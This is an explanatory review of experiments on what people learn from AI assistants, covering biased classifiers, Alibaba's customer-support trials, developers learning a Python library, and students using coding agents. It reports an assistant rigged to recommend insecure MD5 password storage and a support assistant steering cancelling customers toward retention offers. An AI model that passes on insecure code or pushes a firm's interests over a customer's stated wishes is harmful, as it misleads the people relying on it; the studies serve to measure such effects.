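People can amplify one another's biases when they see many opinions at once. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, recruited 2,400 online workers to judge whether displays of 100 dots contained more green or more blue. Some workers earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which inclined them to see more of it. Those working alone chose the bonus colour 56.2% of the time. Those who first saw how earlier participants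 had answered chose it 61.8% of the time, but they were also more accurate than those working alone (64.6% against 60.8%).

Hardy and colleagues describe the choice with a formula for the log-odds of answering "green", where p is the probability of that answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Here k is the number of earlier participants, out of n, who said "green". γ is the evidence in the dots, β is the person's own bias, and α is the weight the person gives to each earlier opinion. In the groups with a bonus, the estimates were about 0.23 for α and 0.37 for β. With these values, a person biased towards green who sees a display with no majority (γ = 0) says "green" about 59% of the time if the earlier opinions are evenly split, and about 70% of the time if six out of eight were "green". Each "green" answer then goes into the tally for the next group.

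Random errors largely cancel out in such a tally, but a shared bias remains. A network trained on thousands of answers pools opinions in a similar way. In Glickman and Sharot's human condition, by contrast, people saw only one person's answer to each group of faces, although the advisers also saw the running count across groups. Whether the teacher is a machine may therefore matter less than whether a novice hears single opinions or the pooled view of many people who share a bias. However, the two experiments measured different things. Hardy's participants saw the tally before they answered, so their results show how people use a tally, not what they learn from it.

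### What people learn from an accurate AI

The process by which people learn a bias can also improve their judgment. When participants in the moving-dots experiment worked with the accurate algorithm, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15 at the start. Fifty others worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks, and their average error fell by 3.6 points, with a further improvement of about 0.8 points per block. Keeping novices away from assistants would protect them from learned errors, but they would also miss improvements like these.

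With the biased algorithm, the average size of people's errors hardly changed (14.7 points), even though their estimates had drifted two points to one side. A drift that small is easy to miss among errors that large, so a supervisor would have had to check the direction of the errors, as well as their size, to find the harm.

Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, whereas Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two influences were equal. That calculation depends on how one puts a change in bias and a change in accuracy on the same scale. One of their two methods divides by participants' initial bias, which was close to zero, so the result is unstable. It is safer to conclude that participants did not notice how much the biased algorithm had affected them.

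### Stereotypes

The experiment with Stable Diffusion's portraits of financial managers extended the work to a system that millions of people use. Fifty participants saw 100 screens of three generated portraits, each screen for 1.5 seconds. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing the portraits and 38.2% afterwards. Among the 50 who saw fractals instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was significant (d = 0.46). White men made up 85% of the portraits, so participants' choices moved about a ninth of the way towards that share. No group saw an equally lopsided set of real photographs, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that an AI had made the images.

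In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 people chose the character traits that seemed to fit strangers in photographs. People chose first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Some always received traits that fitted the stereotype of the stranger's gender, which made their choices more stereotyped than before. Others always received traits that went against the stereotype, which reversed their original bias.

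Advice was more persuasive when it agreed with the stereotype. In the second experiment, people's choices reflected 46% of the bias in these recommendations, but only 29% of the bias in those that went against the stereotype. When GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the gap was no longer significant. The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so the experiment measured how far they followed it, not what they would have chosen later without it.

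A similar resistance can stop people from passing on what an algorithm has taught them. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had 177 people play a planning game in chains of eight, with each player watching the previous player's route before choosing one. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that readily explored such routes. The next player scored better, but the improvement soon vanished further down the chain because people copied routes less faithfully when the routes went against their own inclination. The players did not know that an algorithm was involved, so distrust of machines cannot be the reason. A bias that people already share might survive copying better, although the game did not test this.

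### How long the bias lasts and how firm the evidence is

The sad-and-happy experiment measured bias while people were still working with the network. People gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer for the same group, so they couldn't have simply copied it, but they always saw the network's answer a moment later. They may have come to see the faces as sadder, or they may have learned to predict the network and avoid disagreeing with it. To tell which, researchers would have to remove the AI, as Vicente and Matute did in the tissue experiments. The financial-manager experiment comes closer to such a test because people made their final choices after the portraits had stopped, although the delay was short. Glickman and Sharot say further research has to establish how long the effects last.

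The face study's data suggest that a bias can fade with practice. When the third-stage participants first judged faces alone, they called 52.2% of the groups more sad in the first block and 49.2% in the later ones. A bias learned from an AI might fade in the same way once people work alone. But former users in the tissue experiments kept making the assistant's mistake, so this may not happen.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the chain from people to network to people. The lack of replication matters because checking is weak in this field. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, reports reading hundreds of experimental papers on how people work with AI. By his count, fewer than 10% had openly available data, and very few were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to an analysis plan beforehand.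 He advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent, preregistered replications agree.

Glickman and Sharot's work is better than that average. Their data are public, and they repeated the moving-dots and financial-manager results in follow-up experiments. The tissue experiments, run by a different team on a different task, also support the finding that people learn a consistent bias from an AI. There is much less evidence that learning from people is safer. That claim rests mainly on one chain of human advisers, who made only ten judgements each after seeing other people's answers.

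## Customer support agents at Alibaba

The assistants in the tissue and face experiments had a known bias, whereas a firm that buys an assistant for its customer support agents wants it to pass on what good agents do. New agents write to customers all day, and the firm's old chats already contain much of what they need to learn. Customer support therefore offers some of the best evidence for the view that learning from an assistant does more good than harm.

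### The case that assistants spread good practice

An experienced agent knows what to ask a customer whose refund is late and how to phrase the apology, but rarely writes any of this down. A language model trained on the firm's chats can learn these habits and suggest them to a newcomer when they are needed. The newcomer copies them, sees that they work, and eventually uses them without prompting. If this account is right, the weakest agents should gain the most from an assistant, and they should keep some of that gain when the assistant is turned off.

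The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of technical support for business customers. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that, in this study, a GPT-based assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour, with larger gains for less skilled and less experienced workers. They call the study's evidence consistent with the AI spreading the practices of more capable workers. Kubsch also reports that, in the same study, workers still did better during outages of the assistant than before they had it, and that those who had followed its suggestions most closely did best.

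Large gains among novices may come from copying the AI rather than learning from it. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI and work and found productivity gains of 15–30% in field experiments. They also found that inexperienced people tended to gain the most in controlled experiments with simple tasks, but warned that this may reflect "passive pasting", in which workers submit the AI's output unchanged. A newcomer who pastes in an expert's sentence performs like an expert for that message but may learn nothing from it. Pasting and learning produce much the same productivity figures while workers have the assistant.

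### Alibaba's trial

Ni and colleagues ran a randomized trial with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Customers who have trouble with an order on Taobao, its shopping platform, first talk to a chatbot, which passes them to a human agent if it can't help. Most chats are about refunds, and the average chat lasts just under eight minutes. An agent usually handles two or three at once.

The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models, which the company had adapted with data from service chats and orders. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, each as a ready-made message. For example, it might identify a question about a delayed exchange and propose speeding it up. Agents could send a message with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

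The trial covered 5,940 agents, who had all been in the job for less than a year and for about four months on average. It randomly assigned 2,895 of them to have the assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover those four weeks and the four weeks before the launch, with about 2.56 million chats in total.

Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, a tiny change given that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.80 (d is about 0.02). About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant's estimated effect on this share was zero, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same,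 so the assistant could improve the conversation without giving agents new ways to solve the problem.

These figures are effects of access. They compare everyone who had the assistant with everyone who did not, including those who ignored it, and agents used a suggestion in only about 22% of chats. The effect of use is a different quantity, the change to expect if an agent went from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat. Comparing users directly with non-users would give a misleading answer, because agents with lower ratings and less time in the job chose to use the assistant more. Ni and colleagues instead divide the effect of access by the extra use that access produced:

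effect of use = 0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.184 rating points

The division is valid only if access changes ratings through use alone. To check this, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect. But the estimate for these agents was 0.039 points, almost the same as the average effect for everyone, with a standard error of 0.030. The check is therefore too imprecise to show that access had no effect by itself.

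Agents sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Over the four weeks, unedited use rose steadily while edited use stayed about the same. This looks more like pasting than like novices working the suggestions into their own writing, although a person can also learn from a sentence that needed no changes.

### Gains for the weakest agents and losses for the strongest

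Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the launch. The table gives the figures for agents who had the assistant, along with the estimated effect of access on ratings.

| Fifth by earlier rating | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Average rating before | Average rating during the trial | Change | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
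| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.264 | +0.185 |
| Middle | 21.9% | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.135 | +0.076 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.029 | −0.024 |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 |

The weakest agents used the assistant most and improved most, which seems consistent with the assistant spreading good practice. Among the top fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

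But part of this pattern would probably have appeared without any assistant. An agent's average over four weeks depends partly on luck, such as a run of angry customers, so the bottom of a ranking includes many agents who had bad luck and the top includes many who had good luck. Most of them won't have the same luck in the next four weeks, so the bottom group's average tends to rise and the top group's tends to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

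The control group offers a way to remove it. Control agents in the lowest fifth had bad luck too, so their later improvement shows how much to subtract:

effect in the lowest fifth = change with the assistant − change without it, both in the lowest fifth

Ni and colleagues write that they use random assignment to compare agents with and without the assistant within the highest fifth, but the regressions they describe don't make that comparison. The regressions include a fixed level for each agent and a daily effect shared by all agents, but no separate time trend for each fifth. In effect, they compare the lowest fifth's improvement with the average change among control agents of every level, for whom good and bad luck largely cancel out. The estimates in the table are therefore close to the raw changes. The paper gives ratings before and after the launch by fifth only for agents with the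 assistant, so readers can't subtract the control agents' change in each fifth themselves.

Customers gave about 217,000 ratings before the launch, or about 37 per agent. By a rough calculation, luck alone gives an agent's average rating a standard error of about 0.30 (1.80/√37). The averages of the five groups suggest a standard deviation between agents of about 0.65.

share of the variance due to luck = 0.30² / 0.65² ≈ 0.21

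About a fifth of each group's distance from the middle should therefore disappear by itself. The lowest fifth should rise by about 0.2 points, a quarter of its estimated gain, and the highest fifth should fall by about 0.17, more than half of its estimated loss. Luck matters more for agents with few ratings, and the lowest fifth probably contained many of them. The unweighted average of the five estimated effects is 0.153, far above the overall effect of 0.042, which suggests that the lowest fifth supplied much less than a fifth of the data.

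Newcomers also tend to improve in their first months, whatever software they use. If the lowest fifth included more newcomers, the regressions' estimate of the assistant's effect would include that improvement.

The estimated effects of use are hard to believe for a related reason. The estimates imply that going from no use to full use would raise the lowest fifth of agents by 2.144 points, from 2.18 to about 4.33, which is above the average of the highest fifth. The same change would lower the highest fifth by 1.514 points, to about 2.49. An assistant that only suggests opening messages is unlikely to reverse the ranking in this way.

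This doesn't affect the small average gain, because chance determined who was in each of the two full groups. Some of the lowest fifth's improvement is probably real too, since the rough calculation accounts for only part of it. The loss in the highest fifth is much less certain.

Ni and colleagues attribute that loss to disrupted workflow. They think top performers who had the assistant became more likely to leave one customer waiting while they chatted with another. Among the top fifth of agents, time spent in other chats rose by 26.9% per unit of use, and reply times rose by 9.0%. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later ones hardly changed. A customer who returns within minutes is more likely to have had an unfinished conversation than a wrong solution, so the pattern suggests that agents weren't taking on the assistant's errors.

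However, the evidence on workflow comes from regressions of the same form. Before the launch, chats with more time away had lower ratings. Agents with high ratings may therefore have had an unusually calm month with little switching, and would have switched more the next month even without the launch. Ni and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with disruption, not as proof of it.

### Suggestions that did not match the agent's record

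Another possible reason for the loss is that top performers relied on bad suggestions. To test this, Ni and colleagues used the category, such as refund, exchange or repair, that agents must choose at the end of every chat. They inferred the assistant's suggested category from keywords in its messages and counted the suggestion as a mismatch if that category differed from the agent's final choice.

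Agents used mismatched suggestions nearly as often as matched ones. The lowest-performing fifth used 40.4% of matched suggestions and 37.0% of mismatched ones, while the highest-performing fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%. Because top performers used fewer suggestions of both kinds, Ni and colleagues doubt that reliance on mismatched suggestions explains the loss.

For a learner, what matters is how many of the suggestions that end up in use are wrong. Suppose that 10% of all suggestions are mismatches. Among the suggestions that agents use, the share would then be:

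lowest fifth: (0.10 × 0.370) / (0.10 × 0.370 + 0.90 × 0.404) ≈ 9.2%

highest fifth: (0.10 × 0.155) / (0.10 × 0.155 + 0.90 × 0.197) ≈ 8.0%

If agents had chosen suggestions at random, 10% of the ones they used would have been mismatched, so they filtered out very few. The highest fifth of agents did somewhat better in relative terms, using mismatched suggestions about 20% less often than matched ones, compared with about 8% less often for the lowest fifth.

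The true share of mismatches was probably well above 10%. Agents in the lowest fifth used 37.0% of mismatches and 40.4% of other suggestions. Their overall rate was 39.3%, which implies that about a third of the suggestions were mismatches. The same calculation for the highest fifth also gives about a third. At that rate, mismatches would make up about 31% of the suggestions used by the lowest fifth and 28% of those used by the highest.

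That doesn't mean the assistant was wrong a third of the time, because Ni and colleagues counted a suggestion as a mismatch whenever their keywords didn't match it to a category. They also counted general messages such as "How may I help you?", except when the customer was writing for the first time. Such suggestions can still be appropriate. A mismatch can also occur because the customer brings up a second problem later in the chat or the agent records the wrong category.

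The measure can also miss real errors. An agent who believes a wrong diagnosis will probably record the assistant's category at the end, so the suggestion counts as a match. The comparison is therefore least able to find the errors that agents have fully accepted. It is better evidence of how little agents separated good suggestions from bad ones than of how many errors they adopted.

Agents' accounts suggest that they were more careful than this. Alibaba surveyed 834 users of the assistant five months after the trial. Of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote a comment, about half raised concerns about accuracy. Two-thirds of all respondents said that they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, but during the trial agents had used it slightly less when they had more chats open. Agents' descriptions of their reliance are evidently a poor substitute for the logs.

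### Procedures, pace and tone

An assistant trained on a firm's chats can teach the firm's procedures, such as which questions to ask to tell a refund from an exchange, and what to do next. These procedures are useful to a newcomer and mostly have right answers. The same chats also contain the firm's habits, including any that serve customers badly. Ni and colleagues do not indicate that Alibaba used only the best agents' chats. If agents share a slight tendency to blame the courier for late deliveries, a model may do so more consistently than they did, much as the network in the face experiment exaggerated a slight bias in its training labels.

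The trial also partly tests whether agents adopted the assistant's way of writing as a norm. The assistant worked mainly at the start of a chat, when the agent identifies the problem and proposes a solution. With full use, agents' messages in this stage were almost eight Chinese characters longer, against an average of about 16, and their vocabulary was more varied. In the later stages, when agents mostly wrote for themselves, neither the length nor the vocabulary of their messages differed significantly from the control group's. A month with the assistant apparently did not change how agents wrote on their own, at least on these crude measures, which do not cover warmth or formality.

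The agents' faster pace did carry over to the end of the same chat. In the closing stage, they replied 7.7% faster and sent more messages for each one from the customer. They may have learned to take the lead, or a better start may have made the rest of the conversation easier.

Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with just "okay" or "yes". This saves everyone time when the diagnosis is right, but it leaves the agent with less information to notice when it is wrong, and newcomers see fewer of the details that could teach them to diagnose problems.

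Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, provide stronger evidence on tone from a subscription company that gave its chat agents an assistant on different dates during 2021. The dates did not depend on the agents' experience or earlier performance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises the main results, which cover 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents with the assistant replied 22% faster, and a language model rated their messages as containing more information, more solutions and, above all, more empathy.

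In that summary, access to the assistant was worth nearly five months of experience, but the comparison concerns performance with the assistant on.

The timing of the gains is a reason to doubt that agents were learning from the suggestions. If they were, their advantage over colleagues without the assistant should have grown as they saw more suggestions. Zhang and Narayandas found that the advantage appeared at once and then stayed about the same over the first 30 days. They suggest that the tool was easy enough to use without practice. A steady effect fits pasting the suggestions better than gradual learning, although agents might have learned a few simple habits in the first days. Estimates for longer periods are too noisy to settle the question.

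The study also shows how a suggestion can reflect a company's interests. When a customer asked to cancel a subscription because of dietary needs, the assistant proposed that the agent offer a low-fat plan instead. Agents adopted more suggestions in cancellation chats than in most others, and customers' mood improved more there than elsewhere. An agent trained on such suggestions may come to see a cancellation request as the start of a negotiation. Some customers will welcome the offer and others will just want to leave, so whether this is good service is a value judgment, which the agent may make without noticing.

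The assistant helped less with repeat complaints, where it supplied more information but hardly more solutions, and customers' mood barely improved. One customer, who had received several wrong deliveries because of problems at a new warehouse, replied that the credits on offer were "not a solution". Repeat contacts at Alibaba were also unchanged. Together, these results suggest that these assistants are best at passing on how to talk to a customer.

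### Customers' reactions as practice

Kubsch thinks customer support is a special case because the customer responds at once. An agent who sends a suggested message tries out an expert's move and sees how the customer reacts, so following the assistant is itself practice. In his view, people learn procedures this way, by adopting a move and being corrected by the results. Conceptual knowledge is different because learners have to work through an idea for themselves, and no customer replies to tell them when an AI's claim about the world is wrong. He therefore expects AI to narrow the gaps between workers where the goal is performance and correction is immediate, and to widen them where the goal is understanding.

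At Alibaba, the gap between the average ratings of the highest and lowest fifths of agents narrowed from 1.82 points before the launch to 0.87 during the trial. This fits Kubsch's prediction but is weak support for it, because regression to the mean also narrows gaps.

His argument is more convincing for lessons about tone and clarity than for lessons about diagnosis. A customer's next message quickly shows whether an apology sounded sincere or a question was confusing. It is much less likely to show that the diagnosis was wrong, because a customer who receives a confident and friendly answer may be content until the refund fails to arrive. By then the customer may be talking to a different agent, and the one who made the mistake never hears of it. Only about 15% of chats receive a rating, and customers give it when the chat ends, before they know whether the solution worked. At Alibaba,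 ratings improved while repeat contacts did not, so agents could have received more approval without solving any more problems.

A firm can also give agents other feedback. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company that uses an AI tool to assess call centre agents' performance and guide their training. Such feedback could include what happened after the call, which an agent can't learn from the customer's tone.

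The outages in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, as Kubsch describes them, come closest to a removal test in this line of work. They make it plausible that workers learned something from the assistant. But agents usually improve with time, so a comparison with their own earlier performance has to account for added experience. The finding about workers who followed the assistant most closely is also uncertain, because workers chose how closely to follow it, and the keenest may have learned more from every source. Good average performance during an outage doesn't rule out learned errors either. In Vicente and colleagues' 2025 study, medical students who had used the assistant in the tissue task often repeated its mistake after it was removed, although they made almost no other errors.

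Alibaba's trial can't show how agents who had used the assistant would work without it. The company gave the assistant to all agents on 20 February 2024, the day after the trial ended, which also left no control group. Ni and colleagues leave long-run learning and deskilling to future research. An agent who relied on one-click diagnoses from the first month might also never have learned to diagnose problems unaided. To find out, Alibaba could have switched the assistant off for a random group of agents for a week, then checked whether their repeat contacts rose and whether they favoured the categories the assistant had wrongly suggested.

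Other firms may see better results. In a trial registered as *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology firm randomly assigned generative AI tools to sales and support staff over several quarters of 2024 and 2025. This would give habits more time to form than the four weeks at Alibaba.

### When the AI answers customers itself

Alibaba soon moved on to a system that didn't need an agent to press a button. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how, from May 2024, an AI on Taobao talked to some customers directly while a human agent watched. A language model first selected the suitable chats, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The agent took over if they or an algorithm detected trouble.

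A 17-day trial that August covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that service became faster overall, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. In the chats that people still handled alone, service became modestly faster and ratings rose. Because this system gives workers fewer AI-written sentences to copy, newcomers have less chance to absorb the AI's wording or diagnoses by sending them.

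Agents may also pick up other habits from working with the AI. When it handed over a chat because the request was beyond it, agents took a little longer but preserved the quality of the service. When it handed over a chat because the customer was frustrated or sceptical, the outcome was usually bad. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a professor at Tuck who worked on both Alibaba trials, says such customers are hard to win back, and agents know this and make less effort. She compares this to learned helplessness, the apathy of people who have come to believe their actions make no difference. A newcomer who mostly meets angry customers after the AI has failed could learn that trying is pointless, and correcting the AI's answers would not undo that lesson.

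## Software developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested software developers with the assistant switched off, which Alibaba's trial had not done with its agents. Their assistant could write correct code for every task, so the developers had few errors to copy from it. The risk was never-skilling, meaning that they would finish the work without learning enough to recognise wrong code later.

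### A quiz without the assistant

The developers had to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. The other was to retrieve a set of records and handle any that were missing.

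All 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had never used the Trio library. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The others worked without AI. Everyone could search the web, had 35 minutes, and was told to work as fast as possible.

Both groups then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on seven concepts from the tasks. The questions covered what a piece of code would do, why a piece of code failed, and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that the quiz wouldn't penalize syntax errors, which a web search or an AI query easily fixes.

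Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was d = 0.738, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average developer in the unassisted group would outscore about 77% of the assisted group.

The assisted developers finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that may be due to chance. They probably saved more time than that, because all of them finished, while four of the 26 unassisted developers ran out of time on the second task and had their times cut off at the 35-minute limit.

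Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio more than to programming. The unassisted group scored higher at every level of experience, though only four participants had been coding for less than four years.

Shen and Tamkin also had to make sure that the comparison group worked without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Studies without such checks may underestimate the effect of an assistant, because some people in the comparison group are using one too.

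### What developers learn from their own errors

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. It was smallest on the questions about reading code, perhaps because both groups had read plenty of it during the tasks. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The researchers think the unassisted developers became better at debugging because they had more errors to fix. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant.

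Programmers learn how the library works from some of these errors. In Python, calling an asynchronous function creates a "coroutine", a paused job that starts only when the programmer puts the word "await" in front of it. A programmer who forgets the word gets a warning that the coroutine was never awaited. Beginners may make a related mistake when starting a background task. Trio needs the function itself, but they call it first, as in ordinary Python, and pass Trio the resulting coroutine. The program then stops with an error.

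To fix either mistake, a developer has to work out the difference between a function and the paused job it produces, which the quiz tested. A developer whose code ran the first time never had to think about that difference. If an assistant later leaves out an "await", that developer may not notice the mistake, even though they never learned a false rule about it.

This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not test it by varying how many errors people ran into. The assisted developers also spent less time actively coding, which could have reduced their learning in other ways. But typing alone doesn't seem to help, since developers who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

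### Different ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| What the developers did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
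| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without the assistant. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

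But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns can't show what caused the scores. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming could ask good conceptual questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone lost from the start would have needed more help with debugging. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

The assisted group reported learning less than the unassisted group did, and one developer wrote that they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to Trio less closely. These developers judged the assistant's effect on them more accurately than the people in the moving-dots experiment did.

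### Fractions and giving up

Debugging takes persistence as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measures both in a simpler skill, solving fraction problems. The researchers recruited 354 American adults online to solve 15 problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

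On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. A rough calculation separates them:

accuracy on attempted problems = share solved / (1 − share skipped)

with the assistant earlier: 0.57 / 0.80 ≈ 71%

without it: 0.74 / 0.89 ≈ 83%

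So the former users gave up more often and also made more mistakes on the problems they tried.

This experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the unassisted group but only six of the 191 in the assisted group (a few may have failed an attention check instead). If the assisted group contained the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them stayed in. In the extreme case that those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the assisted group would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would disappear.

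The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. Among the 585 people whose data the researchers kept, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%, a small but statistically significant difference (d = 0.20). Former users also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7% for the others, but this difference was not significant. A third experiment, with 168 people and reading-comprehension questions, found larger gaps. Former users solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. All three experiments found lower accuracy among former users, but the evidence on giving up is less consistent.

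People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly got answers from it later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the people who never had an assistant. The Trio developers showed a similar pattern. However, the 12% who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the 77% in the unassisted group, even though both had worked without help. This is probably because people who turn down help differ from the rest to begin with. The three easy problems at the start hadn't revealed that difference, so similar hidden differences may explain why people who asked for hints scored better.

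Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can manage by themselves. No one has tested either idea directly. Losing a helpful tool halfway through a low-paid task may also just be annoying. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted even until the next day.

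### Coding agents

The developers learning Trio had to ask their assistant for code and then put it into their program. Coding agents edit the program directly, and the user mainly gives instructions and reviews the changes. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because using an agent requires less of the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent based on GPT-4.1. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, such as what a function was for and how the site would behave if a line changed.

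Students who used the agent built more accurate sites in less time but understood them much less well (d > 0.8). With the agent, students who had done poorly on an initial test of web programming produced sites as accurate as those of stronger students, but they still understood their code less well. An employer who judged trainees by their finished code would have had trouble telling the weaker students from the stronger ones.

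Reviewing the agent's changes did not make up for this. Students who approved the changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next instruction. But the students who reviewed file by file had also done better on the initial test, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own site with only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, if anything, because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse. That adjustment is open to question because the agent had improved the first version, so comparing students with equally good sites undoes the random assignment. The test also removed only some of the AI help, since students still had the chatbot.

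*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with a homework-style programming assessment, similarly reports higher performance but lower retention among students with AI.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a randomized experiment, participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI. When they later answered questions about the task without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did better. But the questions were about the same problem, so former users could do well by remembering what the AI had told them, without having to apply a skill to a new case as the fraction solvers did.

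Longer studies are less clear because none assigned AI use at random. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compared two earlier versions of an introductory programming course with one that allowed AI but included interviews with students about their code. Exam scores did not change significantly. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers whose practice records suggested that they had begun using AI. Among newer programmers who reached a major student contest where AI is banned, those whose habits had shifted most towards AI use tended to do better. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds let through people who used AI to add to their practice and kept out those who used it to avoid practising. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects the average learner.

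### Insecure code and other faults

A developer may also pick up a specific fault from an assistant, as people did in the tissue experiments. Security flaws are a likely example, because insecure code often works until someone attacks it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, cite an earlier finding that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote for high-risk situations was vulnerable.

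Developers often accept insecure code from AI assistants. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gave some of their 76 freelance developers an assistant rigged to recommend storing passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat easily. Of the developers who were warned about insecure suggestions, 32% still accepted weak code, often with confidence.

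Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional engineers work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first instruction, although they had just discussed it in an interview, and only two found flaws that the task description hadn't pointed out. In one case, the AI had written a profile page that accepted any user number sent with a request, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. Engineers who had used AI throughout their careers did no worse than those who had trained before it, but with two successes among 14 people, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

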